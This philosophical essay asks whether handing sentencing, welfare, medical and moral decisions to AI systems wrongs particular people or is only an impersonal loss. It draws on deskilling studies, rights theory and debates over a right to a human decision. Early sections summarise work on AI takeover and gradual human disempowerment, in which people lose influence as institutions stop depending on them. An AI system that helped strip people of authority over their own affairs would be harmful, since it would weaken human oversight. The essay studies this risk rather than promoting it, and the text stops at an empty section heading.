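# Whether the loss of human judgment wrongs anyone or only makes the world worse

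## The loss in question and the two ways to object to it

People already hand many decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If this continues for long enough, human beings may stop judging for themselves. Machines would sentence offenders, allot welfare payments, choose treatments and decide what a daughter ought to do about her dying father, and no person would be left who could do these things instead. It is easy to feel that something would have gone wrong, even if the machines decided well, but harder to say what. One objection is that the loss would wrong particular people, whether living, dead or not yet born. The other is that it would be bad in the way the death of a language might be, regrettable although it wrongs nobody in particular. The difference has practical consequences, since a court case generally requires a claimant, while laws that protect landscapes and old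 buildings often apply without one.

### Judgment and three ways to lose it

Judgment here means weighing the reasons in a particular case, deciding the case, and answering for the decision. A magistrate does all three by hearing out a shoplifter, choosing community service instead of a fine, and defending the sentence to an angry shopkeeper, while a clerk who looks up the sentence in a table does not.

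Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make, or settle it in practice, often with the person still involved. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve the term for cases where someone takes a system's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought, so asking a chatbot for background information does not count. They concede that nobody yet knows how common delegation in this strong sense is, because most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use and do not observe people making decisions.

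"Losing judgment" can mean several things. People may lose the skill, so that they judge cases badly. They may lose the authority, so that they judge as well as ever but their judgments no longer decide anything, like a retired judge who reads trial reports and would have decided most of the cases correctly. Or the practice may disappear, so that nobody judges, teaches judging, or holds anyone to account for their judgments.

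Any of these can be lost without the others. A doctor whose signature the law requires, but who can no longer read the scan, has authority without skill. The loss of the practice is the hardest to see from outside. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, describes something close to it called "capacity dissolution", in which the decision or document still arrives but the people who rely on it can no longer explain, contest or repair it. In one of Yao's examples, a public agency sends an applicant a correct and consistent decision, but no one the applicant can reach can explain why the rule behind it took that form. Yao distinguishes this from ordinary deskilling because it can happen even when specialists keep their skills, the system performs perfectly and a formal route of appeal exists.

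Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer build good lives for themselves) and disenfranchisement (humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation). Disenfranchisement is roughly the loss of authority on the largest scale. Bales mostly leaves aside how undesirable any of these would be.

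### How it could happen without a takeover

All of this can happen without a machine seizing anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks cannot ignore them for long. This second safeguard is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it missing. If AI does the work more cheaply, the systems need people less, and people's deliberate efforts to steer them lose much of their force too.

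The pressure works through choices that each look sensible. A firm that lets an AI system pick suppliers and investments decides faster than a rival that insists on a human sign-off, so the rival follows or loses business. States face the same pressure from other states. Once people expect machines to take over a task, training for it also stops being worthwhile, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". The human alternative then gets worse before the machine arrives, making the next delegation look more reasonable. In law, systems that now draft contracts could later draft statutes, interpret them and decide cases, and the law could grow too complicated for a person to deal with unaided.

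Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would check one another, for example that the state would restrain the market. If the state taxed AI companies and paid an income to everyone who had lost a wage, it would repair the economic damage but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

In the worst scenario, people cannot afford food or land, and it is obvious who has a complaint. This is less clear in the milder scenario, "relative disempowerment", where growth is strong, crime is low and public services work, but people have less and less say in any of it.

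This forecast depends on many conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that humanity could permanently lose its influence while staying alive and prosperous. But they insist that delegation alone does not amount to such a loss, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. Whether the loss would wrong anyone does not depend on how likely it is.

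### What researchers have measured

The measurements so far concern skill, and they are narrower than the headlines about them.

The most discussed study comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The system ran only on some days, so doctors who now used AI regularly still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. They were performed by nineteen doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,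 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still about 31% lower.

That is a large drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, trends over time and a changing mix of patients as other possible explanations. The later patients were a little younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a wider review of research on people working with AI, describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

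A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of cases across the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, and their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate. This trial was not randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The trial could have missed a small decline among the experienced doctors, but probably not one as large as the Polish figure, although the two studies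 counted slightly different things.

The best evidence of a loss from 2026 comes from randomised experiments outside medicine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. About half worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar that would give them the answer if they asked. The others worked alone. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got the same three test problems.

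| Experiment | Task | Solved unaided, after AI help | Solved unaided, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | Fractions | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The researchers ran a second experiment to fix a flaw in the first, which had excluded people who solved too few practice problems. Weak participants could pass this screen only if they had an AI to help them. With a proper pretest, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had used the AI for hints did about as well as those who had worked alone (76% against 77%), while those who had asked it for answers did worse (65%). This last comparison was not randomised, because people chose how to use the AI.

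Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. That is a large claim to rest on a session of about fifteen minutes with the test immediately afterwards, and they say they do not know whether the effect lasts a day. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise concludes that experiments of this kind do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. Some of the gap may also reflect missed practice rather than lost ability, because the control group had by then done about a dozen problems on its own.

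Each of these studies shows, at most, a loss in one task with checkable answers, not a loss of judgment as such. Subtracting fractions involves no weighing of reasons for and against, and the Polish doctors went on deciding what to do about the polyps they found. Research on pilots comes somewhat closer to showing a loss of judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that cockpit automation leaves the handling of the aircraft largely intact but erodes the ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The same review also includes contrary evidence, such as two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills. It also distinguishes knowing what to want from being able to check what one gets, both of which people call "judgment", and only the second obviously decays without practice. The loss of authority and the loss of the practice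 are separate from these, and either could be complete without any change in a test score.

### An invented country

It is easier to see what the loss might amount to in a case where it is total and nothing else is wrong. The following country is an invented example.

The imagined country is prosperous and decently governed, and over sixty years it hands its sentencing, welfare, medical and moral decisions to AI systems. For the first ten years the systems only advise. Judges see a suggested sentence, caseworkers a suggested payment, doctors a suggested treatment, and ordinary people ask their phones whether to forgive a brother or move a mother into a home. The advice is very good. In the tenth year, after a referendum, parliament makes the systems' decisions final in the courts, welfare offices and hospitals. Law faculties close their sentencing seminars, and schools drop the lessons in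 which children used to argue about hard cases. No law covers private moral questions, but people gradually stop settling them without asking the systems, and later stop noticing that there was anything to settle. People therefore lose the authority to decide first, more or less overnight in public life. They lose the skill of judging over decades, and by the sixtieth year the practice of judging has gone too.

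The systems decide well throughout, by standards that the voters of the tenth year would have endorsed. Criminal sentences are more consistent than before, patients live longer, and another system carefully reviews every appeal. These generous assumptions are meant to rule out complaints about error, bias and cruelty, which would be good complaints but not about the loss of judgment. Yao similarly imagines an AI that executes every task flawlessly, but denies it any authority over what the tasks are for. In the invented country, the systems have that authority too.

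Its people fall into three groups. The first were adults in the tenth year. They had made judgments at work and at home, and most of them gladly gave this up. The youngest of them are 68 by the end. The second group were children when the change came. An eight-year-old girl, for example, might have just begun to argue with her teacher about whether a punishment was fair, then grown up in a place where such arguments changed nothing. The third group were conceived afterwards. They have never made a judgment that mattered or seen an adult do so for a living, and they do not miss it.

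### Bad for someone, or simply bad

An impersonal bad is something that makes the world worse without having to be worse for anyone. Suppose a village fiddle tune dies out because the last player's grandchildren prefer other music. They enjoy that music, the player never minded, and nobody now alive knows the tune existed. Someone who considers this case and thinks the loss is a pity, without supposing that anyone is worse off, is treating it as an impersonal bad.

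The person-affecting view says that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone. Most people reason this way about small matters. Suppose a guest objects that a dinner menu has no vegetarian dish, and the host replies that no vegetarians are coming. If that is true, the objection no longer applies, and it would be odd for the guest to insist that the dinner was still worse without one. Defenders of the person-affecting view hold that all claims about good and bad work like this, including claims about the fiddle tune.

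People can be badly off without having been wronged. To wrong people is to fail them in a way that gives them, and not only onlookers, a complaint. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop across the road is worse off, but the competitor has not wronged her.

With these distinctions in hand, there is a short argument that the invented country has wronged nobody.

1. A wrong needs a victim, someone with a claim that somebody else has failed to honour.
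2. The first group agreed to give up judging.
3. Later people never had the capacity to judge, so nobody took it from them. Nor would they have existed otherwise, since a country with a different history would have brought different couples together and produced different children (philosophers call this the non-identity problem).
4. So no one is wronged.
5. So if the loss is bad, it is impersonally bad.

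Each premise of the argument has some plausibility, but the "if" in the last step matters. Someone who holds the person-affecting view and thinks that nobody in the country is worse off will conclude that the loss is not bad at all and that the uneasy feeling about it is a mistake. The step from 4 to 5 is also too quick as it stands. A man who knowingly smokes for forty years harms himself, and perhaps nobody has wronged him, but the damage to his lungs is hardly an impersonal bad. To reach its conclusion, the argument has to show that the loss leaves no one worse off, not only that no one has a complaint.

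The second group is a more immediate difficulty because it fits none of the premises well. The girl of eight did not agree to anything and was too young to do so. Her parents voted, but their agreement was not hers. She was alive before the referendum, so she does not owe her existence to its result. Nor is it quite true that she never had the capacity, since she had the beginnings of it before the adults around her stopped helping it develop. She also meets the first premise's requirement of a victim, because she is a definite person to whom other people owed an upbringing.

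## What it takes to wrong a person

To say that other people owed the eight-year-old girl an upbringing is to say that she had a right to one. But the word "right" has several meanings, and some kinds of right impose no duty on anyone.

### Claims and the duties that match them

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919), complained that lawyers used "right" indiscriminately for claims, privileges, powers and immunities. A claim, or claim-right, is a right in the strict sense, with a matching duty. If a landowner has a right against her neighbour that he stay off her field, he has a duty to her to stay off it. These are two descriptions of one relation, just as "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna" are.

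A privilege is only the absence of a duty. Hohfeld imagines the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, without agreeing to keep out of his way. He violates none of their rights by eating the salad, and an owner who grips the dish so hard that he can't eat violates none of his. A power is the ability to change someone's legal position, as a magistrate does when sentencing someone, and an immunity is protection against such a change.

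Much of what the invented country took from its magistrates was a power rather than a claim. A retired magistrate may still read about a shoplifter in the newspaper and decide what he deserves, but that privilege is worth little now that she has lost the power to pass sentence. Parliament wronged her only if she had a claim to keep that power, and magistrates do not normally have a personal claim to remain magistrates. The shoplifter may have a better case, if people have a right to have a human being decide what happens to them.

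### Doing wrong and wronging someone

If a man promises to help a friend move house on Saturday and then stays in bed, he has acted wrongly, and he has wronged his friend. Suppose another man finds a fine painting in the attic of a house he has inherited. The painter is long dead and left no wishes about it, and nobody else knows it exists. The man burns it because he wants the space. Many people would say he should not have burned it, but it is hard to name anyone he has wronged.

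Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, calls a judgment that one person wronged another "bipolar", because it joins two people, and a judgment that someone simply did wrong "monadic". A judgment can be monadic even when the act involved a second person. Thompson's example is a lie told to someone prying unjustly into the liar's affairs. The liar may have cause to be ashamed, but he does not seem to have wronged the person prying. Thompson finds the same contrast in law. A suit for breach of contract sets one named person against another, while a guilty verdict concerns the defendant alone. Even when a crime has a victim, she figures in the verdict only as what the defendant acted wrongly upon, a role that a rare bird or an old building could also fill.

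In *Bipolar Obligation*, Stephen Darwall (2013) leaves room for moral obligations that nobody owes to anyone. His possible examples are obligations not to destroy beauty wantonly and not to foul the environment. If such obligations exist, the man in the attic broke one. This possibility is missing from the short argument about the invented country, where the voters of the tenth year might have acted wrongly without wronging anybody.

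### Four marks of a wronged party

The friend waiting with her boxes differs in four ways from a neighbour who only hears about it. She has a complaint of her own and can resent what the man did to her, while the neighbour can only disapprove. She could have waived his duty on Friday, and he would then have been free to stay in bed. He owes her an apology, and perhaps the cost of hiring a van. She also had the standing to demand beforehand that he turn up.

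Darwall gives a similar list for anyone who has received a promise, and adds that only she can forgive the person who breaks it and that any apology must be addressed to her. He points out that a sincere admission of guilt in the promise-breaker's diary would not be an apology, even if she found it, because it was not addressed to anyone. Margaret Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands: A Response to Kamm*, puts most weight on demanding, and treats a duty to someone as equivalent to that person's standing to demand the action. Nobody has any of these marks in the case of the painting. A passer-by who saw the smoke and guessed its source could criticise the man, but could not have given him permission.

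Some of the marks can be present without the others. A neglected infant has a complaint if anyone does, and years later she may reasonably want an apology from her parents. But she could not have waived their duty, and other people would have had to make any demand for her. The eight-year-old girl is in much the same position. She could hardly have released her teachers from teaching her to argue about hard cases, and the fact that she never demanded it doesn't count against her.

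Waiving a claim also takes more than not minding. Thompson insists that being content with what someone does, however content, is not the same as giving him consent. He mentions the traditional Jewish wedding, in which the bride does not sign the marriage contract but others watch her for signs of despair and call the wedding off if they see any. Whether the wedding goes ahead depends on what she wants, but she has not given anyone permission. The third group in the invented country do not miss judging, but if they have a claim to it, their contentment does not waive it. The first group did vote. A voter who said yes may well have released her fellow citizens from whatever they owed her, but it is less clear that she could release them from what they owed a neighbour who voted no.

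### Interests or control

Philosophers have two main theories of what it is to have a right, and they disagree about how far the power to waive matters.

On the interest theory, a right protects something that is good for its holder. Joseph Raz, whom Thompson quotes, holds that someone has a right if and only if she can have rights and, other things being equal, an aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. Having an interest is not enough for a right. A man may badly need his aunt's house, but he has no right to inherit it unless his need is reason enough to put her under a duty to leave it to him. Neil MacCormick (1976) defends a closely related view in *Children's Rights*. He holds that saying all members of a class have a right to a certain treatment presupposes that the treatment is normally good for every one of them, and so important that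 it would be wrong to withhold it from any.

On this theory, people in the third group could have a right to develop their judgment even if they don't want it or have never heard of it. Anyone claiming this right for them must show that their interest is weighty enough, and Raz doubts that one person's interest in a good shared by a whole society usually is.

MacCormick's version also implies that some familiar reasons for keeping people in charge do not show that anyone has a right to it. Someone could argue that children should be well cared for because they would then be plumper to eat (an example MacCormick borrows from Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal*) or, more seriously, because neglected children grow up to cost taxpayers money. Neither argument could show that children have a *right* to care, since both treat their well-being as a means to something else. Similarly, a government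 might sensibly train a few human judges in case the machines fail, but that would not give the trainees a right to the training.

H. L. A. Hart and Hillel Steiner defend the will theory, on which a right is control over another person's duty. Leif Wenar, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, quotes Hart calling the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". On this view, the friend has a right to help with her move because she decides whether the man has to come. The power to waive or demand his help is what her right consists in, whereas on the interest theory that power usually accompanies a right.

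Under the will theory, a being who cannot choose has no rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* lists children, severely mentally disabled people and the comatose among those the theory excludes. If the people of the invented country became unable to decide whether to hold others to their duties, they too would stop having rights, and after that nobody could violate their rights. The loss of judgment might therefore end their rights without violating any right.

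The loss would have to go further than it has in the invented country for this to happen. A woman who asks her phone whether to let her brother off a debt, and always does as it advises, is still the only person who can release him. The control Hart had in mind is an authority, and people can keep an authority they exercise badly or only on advice. Causing someone to stop holding rights can also violate a right, as murder does. People who were capable of choice when the process began might have had a claim that nobody destroy that capacity. On the will theory, people who never acquired it would never have had any claims.

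MacCormick thought that children refuted the will theory. He argued that every child has a right to be nurtured, cared for and if possible loved, and that a baby cannot release its parents from their duty to provide this. Will theorists can reply that parents must look after their babies, but that calling this the baby's right adds nothing. Hart once suggested that talk of babies' rights was perhaps an "idle use" of the expression. Alternatively, will theorists can say that the child does have a right, because somebody else controls the parents' duty on its behalf.

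MacCormick convincingly answers the suggestion that a representative could waive the duty on the child's behalf. The representative would normally be a parent, and here the parent is the one who owes the duty. Nor should anyone else have the power to waive it. A court that takes a child into care finds someone else to do what the parents failed to do, but it does not release them from their duty, since the state may still punish them for neglect. Welfare officers lack the free choice that the will theory requires, because they must make sure that a child who needs more care gets it.

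His answer to Hart's doubt about the word "right" is weaker. A will theorist can agree that parents owe their babies care, and even that neglect wrongs a baby, while keeping "right" for cases of control. This saves the theory, but it can then no longer show that someone without rights has no complaint. De Kenessey (2019) argues on other grounds that being obligated to someone is not the same as that person's having a right.

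MacCormick is also sure that every child has a right to an education up to the limits of its abilities, but much less sure whether the duty to provide it falls on the parents, the local authority, the central government or a church. He sees nothing odd in this. Under a Scottish statute of 1964, the children of someone who dies without a will have a right to the estate immediately, before there is an executor with a duty to hand it over. If rights can come before duties in this way, the eight-year-old girl can have a claim that somebody keep arguing with her about punishments, even if nobody has settled who.

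The interest theory has its own counterexample. Frances Kamm, whom Thompson cites, imagines a person who has a duty to pray for a sick man's recovery. The sick man's interest in recovering is the reason for the duty, but he may have no right to the prayers. A government's duty to preserve human judgment could likewise rest on its citizens' interests without being a duty to them.

### Duties owed to persons

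Thompson suspects that both theories assume what they are supposed to explain. A duty can depend on Sylvia's interests without being a duty to her, as Kamm's example shows, and it can depend on what she wants without being a duty to her, as the wedding example shows. The theorist therefore has to specify the right kind of dependence, and that description may already include the special relation between the two people.

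Thompson therefore starts from the relation, and defines a person as someone who can wrong others and be wronged by them, always under some system of rules. In his simplified Roman Empire, a slave has no standing in any court but can complain like anybody else if his master cheats at a board game. It is fairly clear what makes someone a party to law or a game, but not what makes someone a party to morality. Thompson considers answers in the style of Hume, Aristotle and Kant, and concludes that none of them seems to work. So there is no agreed test for whether a person of the sixtieth year counts as someone whom others can wrong.

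Darwall explains the relation in terms of authority. If a man has an obligation to his friend, she has an individual authority to make demands of him and hold him to account, and she may choose whether to use it. Everyone also has what Darwall calls representative authority, the standing to blame wrongdoers as a member of the moral community. He compares the two kinds of authority to civil and criminal law. An injured person decides whether to sue, and the state generally cannot sue for her, but it can prosecute whether or not she wants it to. Darwall thinks that individual authority cannot exist without representative authority. He concentrates on obligations between adults but allows that people may also have obligations to young children and animals.

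R. Jay Wallace reverses this order. In *The Moral Nexus* he treats directed duties as basic. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he conceives of all interpersonal right and wrong as duties that people owe to one another, each matched by a claim. These duties do not depend on any agreement. Wallace wrote on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2019) that people owe it to strangers on a pavement not to get in their way, although they have never promised them anything. Anyone whom a person's actions might affect can have a claim on that person.

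That makes for many possible claimants, but it also matters more if none of them has a claim. On Wallace's view, the man who burned the painting broke no moral obligation to other people, and there is no other kind of interpersonal wrong he could have committed. In *The Deliberative Significance of Moral Obligations*, Lukas Naegeli objects to the relational approach partly because of its scope. If Wallace is right and nobody had a claim that human judgment continue, we can regret what the voters of the tenth year did, but we can't accuse them of wronging anyone or breaking a duty of this kind. On Darwall's view, anybody might still have grounds to blame them.

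### Wrongs without rights

Darwall and Wallace agree that to wrong someone is to violate a right of hers. In *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, Julian Jonker (2023) separates this claim from Hohfeld's, which matched rights with duties. Jonker traces to Jeremy Bentham the idea that rights also match wrongings, so that a person is wronged exactly when someone inappropriately fails to do what she had a right to have done.

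Nicolas Cornell, a legal philosopher, rejects Bentham's idea. One of his main examples is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, a famous American tort case. A railway employee carelessly pushed a passenger who was boarding a train, and the passenger dropped a parcel of fireworks. The explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing about thirty feet down the platform. Judge Cardozo held that she could not recover damages. He reasoned that nobody could have foreseen a danger to someone so far away, so she had no right to the employee's care, and without such a right she had not been wronged. Cornell agrees that she had no such right but thinks the railway still wronged her, because it would make sense for her to resent what happened and expect an apology.

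Cornell says the same about a father whose daughter accused him of sexual abuse after a physical therapist had hypnotised her and, the father alleged, planted false memories. A court in Maine dismissed the father's suit because the therapist, in treating the daughter, owed duties only to her. Cornell thinks the therapist could still owe the father an apology for what he did to *him*.

Scott Hershovitz's *Wrongs Without Rights* (2017) explains the theory behind these cases. Rights determine in advance who may demand what, while wrongs determine who may complain afterwards. Demands and waivers therefore belong with rights, and complaints and apologies with wrongs. Cornell suggests that the old dispute between the will theory and the interest theory rests on confusing rights with wrongs, and that the will theory is roughly true of rights and the interest theory of wrongs. Cornell's 2025 book,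 *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart*, adds the example of promises of love. Someone promised love may not demand it, let alone enforce the promise, but she has a complaint if the love never comes.

Sandy Steel (2025), in *Are Wrongs Always Right Violations?*, doubts several of these examples. If Palsgraf had seen the scales that hit her starting to topple, it seems she would have been allowed to push them towards the employees. That looks like the kind of protection rights give people, so perhaps she had a right after all. And a promise to love a partner's child gives the person who made it a special reason to try, as promises that create rights do.

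Hershovitz's objection is more worrying. Suppose the therapist never hypnotises anyone but gossips to the daughter about another patient, whose father abused her. The daughter starts to imagine that her own father did the same and accuses him. While driving to see his lawyer, he hits a child who has run into the road. The gossip wronged the other patient, but it would be strange to say that it also wronged the child. Yet if prior rights do not limit who has a complaint, it is hard to see what does.

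Cornell may be wrong about particular cases and still have shown that the short argument needs more support. The argument's first premise is that every wrong needs a victim with a claim. If people can be wronged without having had a right, that premise is false, and proving that nobody has a right to human judgment would not show that its loss wrongs no one.

The girl who is eight in the thirtieth year may later have a son. Her school owed him nothing when it dropped its lessons, because he did not exist. But on Cornell's view he could have a complaint against the school, much as the father has one against the therapist, if the school wronged its pupils by dropping the lessons and he was worse off for having a mother who could not help him think through a hard choice. He would have to show both the wrong and the injury, and the injury is hard to establish if he would never have been born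 in a country that kept its lessons. The length of the causal chain is less of a problem for him than for the child in the road. Hershovitz excuses the therapist because there was nothing the therapist should have done to guard against that accident, whereas anyone who stops teaching children to judge can foresee that they will have little to teach their own children.

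## Whether handing decisions to machines wrongs the people judged

The son can complain about the school only by way of his mother. A shoplifter whom a machine sends to prison can complain more directly that a human being should have decided his case. If he is right, the invented country's courts and welfare offices have been wronging people since the tenth year, and there are victims even if we don't count the unborn.

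### The case for a human decision

The main defences of a right to a human decision share a structure.

1. An authority that decides a grave matter owes the person concerned more than a correct result. It also owes her a certain kind of treatment in reaching it.
2. Only a human decision-maker can give her that treatment.
3. So a machine's decision fails her even if it is correct.
4. So, in grave matters, she has a right to a human decision.

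The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) supports the first premise in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* by contrasting a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Patients want the diagnosis to be right and hardly care who or what produced it. A robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but letting it pass sentence seems to sacrifice what Tasioulas describes as reciprocity among fellow citizens.

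*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) says that machine decisions lack explainability, accountability and solidarity. A litigant wants the reasons that justify the decision to be the reasons that produced it. A system called Lex Machina predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as top patent lawyers, but it relies on such things as the judge's name and the sum at stake. A litigant also wants a judge who chose to apply the law and can answer for doing so. A judge who shows mercy to a man with an abusive childhood may be thinking that she could have ended up in his place, so the same lenient sentence would not mean the same thing coming from a machine.

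A better machine might meet the demand for explanation, and a conscious, autonomous one might even answer for its decisions. Ober and Tasioulas think solidarity would still be missing, because the machine would not share the human condition. If the invented country's systems are that good, the argument depends entirely on solidarity. Yet Tasioulas elsewhere lists solidarity and mercy among the important values to which people have no right. These claims are consistent, just as the value of friendship helps to explain why people have a right to associate even though nobody has a right to friends. But his view leaves a gap between steps 3 and 4, and Ober and Tasioulas admit that their considerations do not conclusively defend the right.

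The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, bases the right on dignity. Shany tentatively argues that because AI systems cannot feel empathy or regard someone as more than a collection of data points, subjecting a person to their authority may fail to respect her as a human being. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany makes a separate, legal argument, tracing versions of the right from a French statute of 1978 through Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation to Chinese and African instruments, and concluding that it is well on its way to becoming a human right. But the abstract of a talk by Shany in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Lunchtime Seminars* calls the criteria behind such conclusions "mostly descriptive". They track what lawmakers accept, which could include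 a right that nobody morally has.

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes the boldest claim, that a machine's decision can be an injustice even when human experts agree with it. Judges and doctors already have duties to particular people, including what Susienka, following Darwall, calls recognition respect, which people can expect simply as moral agents. In a grave case, this requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. A judge, for example, must endorse this sentence for this defendant, knowing what it will do to his life. A judge who reads out a system's output has only reported a decision. Sending everyone before the same machine would treat them equally, but nobody would have shown any of them this respect. Requiring an official to sign off may not help, since officials rarely overrule the system and may just end up taking the blame for it.

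### Huq's search for a foundation

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for such a right and found none sufficient. He argues that every machine decision already involves human judgment, because people choose the system's training data, its target and the facts it considers. The right must therefore be to have a person decide after the machine has classified someone.

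Accuracy does not support the claim that handing decisions to machines wrongs the people judged. Huq argues that machines usually make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do. One study of domestic-violence defendants found that switching from judges to a forecasting tool could cut repeat offending from 20% to 10% among those released.

People may also want a hearing for its own sake. Huq doubts that dignity always favours a hearing before a human. A defendant may have to stand in public while a powerful stranger, who perhaps dislikes him, goes through his failings in a few minutes. A machine would spare him that. Any remaining wish for a human judge may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that the next generation may not share. The hope of mercy cannot support a right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

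A hearing can also reveal facts. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, and nobody caught the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that undeserving applicants, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", would appeal too, perhaps more skilfully, and that a reviewer could not easily tell them from the Catherines. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions worse. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, and in some places almost doubled. In his view, Taylor has a grievance if the system was flawed, but not merely because it got her case wrong.

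Other arguments concern how the state decides. Some people hold that it must give reasons, but officials often give none, for example when they stop someone in the street, and a machine's designers can build reasons into it beforehand. Susienka objects that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him. Huq had already answered that good human judgment also generalises, and that a machine can use evidence about the individual. He makes an exception for cases where a court holds someone responsible for a past act. If a screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner can reasonably bet that it was blue at noon, but a friend who walked past at noon saw that it was. Statistical evidence like the owner's is deficient for assigning responsibility because it would have been the same whatever the accused had done, so a penalty based on it gives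 people no reason to behave. But Huq thinks that this is more the state's problem than the defendant's, and that most official uses of these systems are predictions anyway.

Finally, machine decisions affect society at large. They make state power easier to use, may lull officials into trusting the output, and may favour whoever holds the most data. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks audits and regulation would address them better than a "retail" right, which operates only when an individual invokes it. The same reasoning applies to the loss of human judgment. The disappearance of a practice affects society at large, and a right invoked case by case is a haphazard way to prevent it.

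Huq concludes that people should have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court and covering fair procedure, privacy and equality. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese agrees and restates this as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. Coglianese also foresees demands for a right to a machine's decision, and Shany notes that patients might already base such a demand on the right to health. Coglianese points out, among other evidence, that eBay customers who have used its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. But a customer seeking a refund is more like the cancer patient than the defendant.

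The invented country fully honours the right Huq defends, because its systems are assumed to decide well. If that is the only relevant right, its courts and welfare offices have wronged hardly anyone. There may be exceptions, since Huq has in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data. He grants that people might legitimately complain if a machine settled a question of normative reasoning, because it would be the wrong method, and the invented country handed over such questions too. But Huq bases the limits on machine decisions on what the technology can do, so they would loosen as it improved.

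### What the defenders can reply

Huq's unpleasant courtroom does not count against a right to a human decision, just as unfair trials do not count against a right to a fair trial. A judge who rushes through sixty cases in a morning gives the defendants none of the attention Susienka describes, so she fails them too.

The wish for a human judge, though criticized as merely aesthetic, can also have a reason behind it when a decision assigns blame. Suppose a man receives a beautifully worded apology from his brother, then learns that his brother's phone composed it and sent it unread. He has reason to feel cheated, because an apology is worth little unless somebody meant it. A criminal sentence expresses blame as well as imposing hardship, and blame too seems to need somebody who means it. Huq partly concedes this when he says that machines may be unsuited to decisions whose central function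 is to allocate blame. A decision about housing benefit involves no blame, so the case for a human decision is much stronger in the criminal courts than in the welfare office, although defenders of the right to one usually want it in both.

The objection that human judges may make more errors is harder to answer. If they wrongly imprisoned three defendants in a hundred and a machine only one, keeping human judges would mean wrongly imprisoning two more people in every hundred for the sake of human recognition. Ober and Tasioulas therefore defend only a qualified right to a human decision. It would forbid the use of AI for some decisions, and for others it would let people opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have faced biased courts may prefer one.

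A right to opt out lets the defendant choose between the recognition a human judge gives and the lower risk of error with a machine. This version of the right is the easiest to defend, although it does not protect the strangers whom a wrongly released defendant might attack, which was part of Huq's objection.

### What the right would protect

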